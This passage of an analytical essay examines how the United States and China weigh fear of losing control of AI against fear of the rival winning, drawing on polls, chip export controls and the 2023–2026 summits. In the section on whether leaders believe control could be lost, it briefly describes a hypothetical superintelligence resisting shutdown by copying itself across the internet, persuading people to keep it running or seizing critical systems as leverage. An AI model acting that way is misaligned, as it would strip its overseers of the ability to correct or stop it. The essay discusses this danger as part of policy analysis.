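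How pollsters recruit respondents can affect the results as much as who funds the poll. The AI Policy Institute used online panels that people choose to join, while AP-NORC used a panel recruited by random selection. Their results on age were opposite. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 41 per cent of voters under 35 and 73 per cent of those 65 or over were more concerned than excited about AI. AP-NORC found that people under 30 worried more about the pace of AI than people of 60 or over. The questions differed, but where the results conflict, AP-NORC's random sample deserves more trust.

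### Do these polls measure relative gains?

Poll questions about falling behind China measure concern for relative gains only indirectly. To isolate that concern, a pollster has to keep America's outcome the same and change only China's, as Yeung and Quek did with trade. Questions about falling behind usually change both. If America slows down, it might get new medicines later, which is an absolute loss, and China might overtake it, which is a relative one. A person with no interest in China could still oppose a slowdown because it would delay the medicines.

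Choosing safety doesn't imply a low k either. Someone who hated the idea of a Chinese victory could still choose safety because they expected a race to end in disaster.

In RAND's survey, people who knew more about AI considered American leadership more important but were not significantly more worried about Chinese leadership. RAND infers that the worry comes from broader views of competition with China rather than from fears about AI specifically. That is plausible and would fit the trade experiments, in which the partner's identity mattered. But the evidence is indirect, and a correlation in a single survey can't establish why people worried.

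An experiment could measure this better. Everyone would read about an agreement that would cut the risk of an AI catastrophe from 10 to 5 per cent and delay American AI by a year. Half would read that it would also delay Chinese AI by a year, and the other half that it would delay Chinese AI by only six months. The stated outcome for America would be the same, so any difference in support would come from China's shorter delay. Researchers could then vary the reduction in risk to see how much extra safety would make up for China's advantage. If the shorter Chinese delay lowered support by 12 points, and each further percentage point of risk removed raised it by 4, then removing 3 more points of risk would restore the original support.

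Without something of this kind, the polls measure how many people choose safety but not how strongly they prefer it. Someone who considers loss of control slightly worse than a Chinese victory counts the same as someone who considers it a hundred times worse. An 80 per cent majority for safety could be made up of people with either view, and the difference could determine a state's choice in Roussel and colleagues' model.

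These pollsters also questioned the American public, while the models concern governments. AI experts in the surveys described earlier were asked how likely disaster is and how fast AI might progress, but not how much a rival's victory would matter. Officials may know more about both dangers than voters do, and their careers depend on not being blamed for falling behind. People in China might not answer as Americans do. Asking officials, AI researchers and the public in both countries about the same trade-off would show whether the American results apply more widely.

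### Does public opinion move policy?

Public opinion has so far had little visible effect on federal law. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 80 per cent of Democratic voters and 61 per cent of Republican voters wanted stricter regulation of AI, but 蕃新聞 notes that Congress had not passed any. Trump continued to promote AI and data centres as essential to American competitiveness. In the same poll, 57 per cent of voters, including a third of Republicans, thought his administration didn't take the risks seriously enough.

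Politicians can ignore a majority if few people vote on the issue. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who has warned about the dangers of AI, said that AI was not most Americans' top concern and shouldn't be. Neither party had much to gain from the issue at the time. In the AP-NORC survey, 23 per cent trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 per cent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 per cent trusted neither.

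That could change. Matt Levendusky, a political scientist quoted by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, sees potential rewards for either party if it persuades the public that it has the right approach. Days before the November 2026 midterm elections, Mousicos (2026) reported in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* that over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. But this doesn't show that they will change their vote over the issue.

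Public opinion might matter more if a president negotiated an agreement with China. A formal treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the Senate, which almost always requires support from both parties. Republican support for shared safety standards was 17 points lower than for an American safety review, so opponents would have an obvious argument. A president could answer it more easily by showing that inspectors would hold China to the same limits.

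## What have Washington and Beijing done with both fears in view?

A government that feared only its rival would try to keep advanced chips and methods out of the rival's hands and would put no limits on its own AI. If both governments mainly feared losing control of AI, each would accept burdensome limits, such as slower training or foreign inspectors, provided the other did too. Governments with both fears might cooperate where it required little sacrifice and refuse anything that could change who was ahead, much as Washington and Moscow did in 1963.

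Cooperation that requires little sacrifice is weak evidence of what a government fears. A government that cared only about its position could still agree to a hotline, and so could one that just wanted to look responsible. The sacrifices a government is willing to make are better evidence of its motives.

### Early talks, 2023 and 2024

In November 2023 the United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration at the AI summit in Britain. The declaration warned that the most advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm, including through problems controlling it. Later that month Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in California and agreed that their governments would discuss AI.

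American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the shared risks of AI. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their AI industry, so the meeting was partly an argument about the rivalry. The two governments didn't hold a second round of talks before Biden left office.

Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that November that humans, not AI, would decide whether to use nuclear weapons. According to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*, China had resisted saying this publicly, while the Biden administration had adopted a similar rule a month earlier. The United States therefore gave up almost nothing by making the pledge, though China may have given up slightly more. Rendall and colleagues point out that the Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating launch decisions, and that automation might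 appeal to a weaker state that is losing ground.

### The American plan to win

The tone in Washington changed under Donald Trump. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the AI future was "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". That July the White House published an AI Action Plan titled *Winning the Race*, which called for less regulation, faster construction of data centres and better enforcement of export controls. *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes the plan's forecast of an "industrial revolution, an information revolution, and a renaissance".

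The American plan acknowledged that developers often can't explain why a model produces a particular answer, and it recommended more research on how to understand and control AI systems. But it called for this research to happen during the race and proposed no limit on how powerful AI could become. Three days later, China published its own plan for governing AI and proposed a new international organisation. China's plan didn't cap its most advanced systems either.

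### Chips

Export controls are the best evidence that the United States cares about relative gains. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, then Biden's national security adviser, said that the United States used to aim to stay a couple of generations ahead in certain technologies, but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. The following month the administration restricted sales of the best AI chips to China, and it tightened the rules a year later. American companies lost a great deal of business as a result, so the United States accepted an absolute loss to impose a larger one on China.

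A government that feared uncontrolled AI might also want to keep chips from a developer it considered careless. But such a government would probably limit its own developers too, and neither Biden nor Trump capped how powerful American systems could become.

Trump's policy has been less consistent. In April 2025 his administration blocked exports to China of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to satisfy the earlier rules, and in July it reversed the decision. In December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking 25 per cent of the revenue. The H200 is more than six times as powerful as the H20 by the performance measure in the export rules.

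Grieco's formula can show how a share of the revenue might change such a decision. Suppose a sale is worth 2 to the United States and 6 to China. The United States refuses if its k is above 0.5. If China pays an extra 1 for the chips, the values become 3 and 5, and the United States sells unless its k is above 1.5. The actual charge falls on Nvidia, so China pays the extra amount only if Nvidia can raise its prices. The extra money also doesn't make the chips less useful to the Chinese armed forces.

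Commercial gain is the obvious explanation for the change of policy, but officials also argued that selling chips would preserve the American lead by leaving Chinese chipmakers with fewer customers. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in July 2025 that the United States wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted to the American technology stack". If concern for relative gains can justify both blocking a sale and allowing it, we can't judge how strong that concern is from chip policy alone. The ban on the best chips is clearer evidence, because it has stayed in place through every change of policy.

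### Beijing, May 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, the first trip to China by an American president since 2017. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) reports that he and Xi agreed to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) says the meeting made the discussion of AI more pragmatic.

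Both governments had been easing trade restrictions. *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a DigiChina forum run from Stanford University, notes that the United States had relaxed controls on chips such as the H200 but kept strict controls on the most advanced chips, the machines for making them and military technology. China, which had used its own export controls as a weapon, suspended those on rare earths and other critical minerals until November. These were mostly trade concessions, and none limited what either country could build.

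### Washington, September 2026

The first AI talks under Trump were part of a round of trade negotiations shortly before Xi's visit to Washington, as China's commerce ministry confirmed in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Having the same officials negotiate over tariffs and AI could make it easier to trade concessions on one for concessions on the other, but it also makes it easier for a trade dispute over soybeans to hold up talks on AI safety.

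Xi and Trump met at the White House on 24 September. According to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026), it was the first time they had jointly addressed warnings that AI could threaten humanity. Xi said the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to "ensure the development of AI is always under human control". Trump had earlier written on social media that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", which the newspaper took as a sign that he still opposed guardrails.

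Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Earlier that month he told reporters in Ireland, "Whoever wins with AI wins," as ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports. These remarks are the most direct evidence that concern about relative position affects what the president will accept.

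Xi's words sound more cautious, but they also suit a country that is behind. The official account from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), reports him saying that the right approach was to "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other". China would make a large relative gain if the United States stopped guarding its technology. Xi may sincerely fear uncontrolled AI, but he would have reason to say much the same if he didn't.

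At the summit, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue about AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' descriptions, which are almost identical except for the name of the technology. The Chinese government wrote of artificial intelligence, and the White House of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI in general. An "SI incident" in the American text could therefore be a failure of an ordinary AI system.

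CBS News reported that the two sides also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, but that the summit produced no major breakthroughs. Analysts thought the new working groups might still keep disputes from escalating. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, told ABC News that both countries wanted to avoid a catastrophe but also valued AI for global competition, which made it "very difficult to take aggressive action together".

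### Shenzhen, November 2026

Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reported from the Chinese side that the two governments planned to hold the next round of the dialogue in November. Discussing the dialogue on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and wanted them to alert each other directly to serious incidents. He also said that they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences. The plan included no commitment to slow AI development, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

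A week later the governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). These details matter because a warning that reached the wrong office or arrived a day late might not prevent the kind of misunderstanding that Xiao fears.

Trump and Xi met on 19 November in Shenzhen, during a summit of Asian and Pacific countries. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, describes a warm meeting, with a brief hug at the airport.

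Bessent told CNBC the next day that the leaders had reached an agreement on military AI, but he described it in two different ways, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He said that humans must take part in "any military decisions that SI makes", and also that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first version could rule out a drone that chose its own targets, while the second would allow thousands of them once a general had approved the attack.

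The official Chinese account mentions neither version. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports only that Xi called for more coordination on AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. A longer account, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (Yang and Wang, 2026), adds that Trump named superintelligence, along with farm products and energy, as an area for closer cooperation. China may have agreed to what Bessent described and chosen not to publicise it, but until it confirms the agreement, Bessent's word is the main evidence for it. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that more than a week after the meeting, neither government had explained how the agreement would work.

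Even the broader version mainly covers people handing decisions to machines. It would do little about a system that resisted its operators, since a rule requiring human approval for an attack only works if the AI obeys it.

It is unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place as a separate meeting. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue, and the published accounts of the summit don't mention a separate round. Officials may have discussed AI alongside the leaders, met privately or let the date pass without meeting. As of early December, neither government had published any results on testing or the incident channel. Trump and Xi expected to meet again that month at the G20 summit in Miami.

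### How well do the predictions fit?

| Step | Effect on the rival's access to technology | Limit on a country's own AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chip controls, from 2022 | Reduced it | None |
| Nuclear pledge, November 2024 | None | Only in decisions to use nuclear weapons |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Aimed to reduce it | None |
| H200 sales, from December 2025 | Increased it | None |
| AI dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | None | None |
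| New chip restrictions, November 2026 | Reduced it | None |
| Military AI statement, November 2026 | None | Only in military decisions |

Neither government has accepted a limit on how capable its AI may become, which contradicts the idea that fear of a shared loss dominates. The chip controls and the refusal of limits fit a concern for relative position. The incident channel fits the expectation that the two sides will cooperate when they have to give up little, but both could have wanted it for an ordinary reason, such as avoiding a war over a misunderstanding. The H200 sales are harder to explain if relative position is all that matters, unless Lutnick was right about their effect.

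### Is China racing to superintelligence?

If only one country is racing, the case for hurrying to beat the other is much weaker. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* that the story of a US–China race to superintelligence comes mainly from American technology companies, commentators and officials. He finds little evidence that China's government is pursuing superintelligence to gain a decisive advantage. He considers the story dangerous because it gives Americans a reason to avoid regulation and could push China into racing.

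Rendall and colleagues give several examples of Americans talking about AI as a race. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. In August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wrote in favour of actions that would speed up American innovation and "slow geopolitical rivals". China's government has published no comparable plan for AGI.

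CSIS describes China's published strategy as investment in core industries, reliable open-source models and the use of AI throughout the economy. Chinese planners expect AI for specific commercial tasks to pay off sooner than the most advanced models, whereas American investors have invested heavily in AGI. In 2024 China had about 2,027,000 factory robots in operation, more than five times as many as the United States. Surveys disagree about which country uses AI more, but that disagreement concerns the strategy's results, not its aims.

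The slow sales of the H200 also suggest that China isn't putting speed above everything else. Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had ordered few of them because China was trying to build its own chips, which he thought were probably many years behind. A government that expected superintelligence within two or three years, and wanted to get there first, should have bought every H200 it could. Beijing seems to care more about not depending on American suppliers. But a government that planned for a longer race, and feared that Washington might cut off its supply halfway through, would likely do the same.

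Some evidence counts against Ó hÉigeartaigh's view. In April 2023 the Politburo, China's top leadership body, called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*. The phrase can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI such as a chatbot, so depending on the translation, the statement can sound like a call to race for AGI or like industrial policy. Some Chinese companies have stated their goals more clearly. DeepSeek's founder has said that AGI is the company's goal, and the head of Alibaba has announced a plan for superintelligence.

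Low spending is also an ambiguous sign, because a country may want to race but lack the means. According to CSIS, four of China's leading technology companies (Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi) had a combined value of $1.22 trillion in January 2026, about 27 per cent of Nvidia's. They also couldn't legally buy the best chips. With American budgets and unrestricted chips, their plans might be much more like those of American companies.

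Ó hÉigeartaigh seems right about where the story began and the main direction of Chinese policy. But a story that began in the United States could still become true, and the evidence about China's government doesn't settle what its companies are doing. A Chinese company trying only to keep up could reach superintelligence soon after an American one, or first if American companies slowed down. When Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in September, he warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead, "creating significant national security risk".

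### Do leaders believe that control could be lost?

A government that thinks a loss of control is impossible won't give anything up to prevent one, even if it cares little about its rival's gains. Trump's comments suggest that he considers the danger manageable. Rendall and colleagues cite a September *New York Times* report that he said a smart president was all that was needed to rein in AI.

His comment resembles the belief that people could simply switch off a dangerous AI, which Rendall and colleagues consider a fallacy. A superintelligence with almost any goal would have a reason to avoid being switched off, since it couldn't pursue the goal afterward. It might copy itself across the internet, persuade people to leave it running, or break into critical systems and use them as leverage. A smart president would help only if the warning came before the system was powerful enough to do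 these things.

Doubt about the danger can be reasonable. Rose Hadshar reviewed the evidence in 2023 and concluded that it was hard to be very confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large risk to humanity's existence or that it poses none. Rendall and colleagues say that none of their scenarios is inevitable, but they worry that apparent success in aligning AI could make governments complacent, just as decades without a nuclear war have led people to assume that deterrence will always work.

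The AI Action Plan recommends research on controlling AI, and both governments now talk about keeping it under human control, which is some evidence that they take the danger seriously. But research requires little sacrifice compared with a delay, and talk requires even less. If Trump took the danger seriously but feared China more, he would still have reason to welcome domestic rules that made American AI safer with little delay. His wish to keep AI "exactly where it is" suggests either that he doubts the danger or that he thinks even modest rules would make the United States lose its lead.

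There is less evidence about what Xi believes. He has called for human control at the last two summits, which makes outright disbelief less likely. But "human control" could mean keeping AI from escaping its operators, keeping it from spreading opinions the Communist Party dislikes, or keeping weapons from firing without orders. He has announced no limit on Chinese systems that would show how seriously he takes the risk of AI escaping its operators.

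### Other reasons for not holding back

Company lobbying explains some decisions better than others. Nvidia wanted to sell more chips in China and got permission to sell the H200. Technology executives have good access to the president, and several attended the state dinner for Xi. But by September 2026, Amodei, Altman and others wanted to slow down, and Altman wrote that "No amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness." If lobbying by AI companies were the main reason for Trump's resistance, their change of tone should have weakened it. Others, such as Zuckerberg, still wanted to accelerate, though, so Trump could choose which executives to listen to.

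The American economy also depends on AI investment. CSIS reports that growth in the first half of 2025 would have been 0.1 per cent without spending on information-processing equipment and software, which includes data centres. To avoid a recession, a president might therefore oppose a slowdown in AI development even if China had no AI industry. Such a concern for absolute gains fits Trump's decision to sell H200s and his dislike of guardrails, but not the ban on selling China the best chips, which costs American companies money.

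Verification would be a serious obstacle to any deal limiting computing power or capability, but it probably isn't what has stopped the two governments so far, because neither is known to have proposed such a deal. In 1963, talks on a complete nuclear test ban visibly stalled over inspections, but the United States and China haven't reached that stage. If their leaders have held back because nobody could check such limits, one would expect them to invest jointly in ways of checking, and they have announced no such project.

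American officials speak openly of their concern about their country's position relative to China. After the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said that American companies had to keep their technological lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that were being used in cyberattacks. He added that the agreement on military AI had "nothing to do with competition". He presumably meant this as reassurance, but agreements that leave competition aside are also the kind the two governments have been able to reach.

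This concern is hard to separate from disbelief because each strengthens the other. In the first example, a government judged loss of control ten times as bad as a rival's victory. A president with that view who thinks racing adds 1 percentage point to the chance of losing control will race. So will one who thinks it adds 3 points but considers the rival's victory twice as bad as the first president does. Their policies would look the same, but they would change their minds for different reasons. A serious accident that showed how easily people could lose control might persuade the first president to hold back. The second already accepts that the danger is substantial and would be more interested in proof that China was holding back too.
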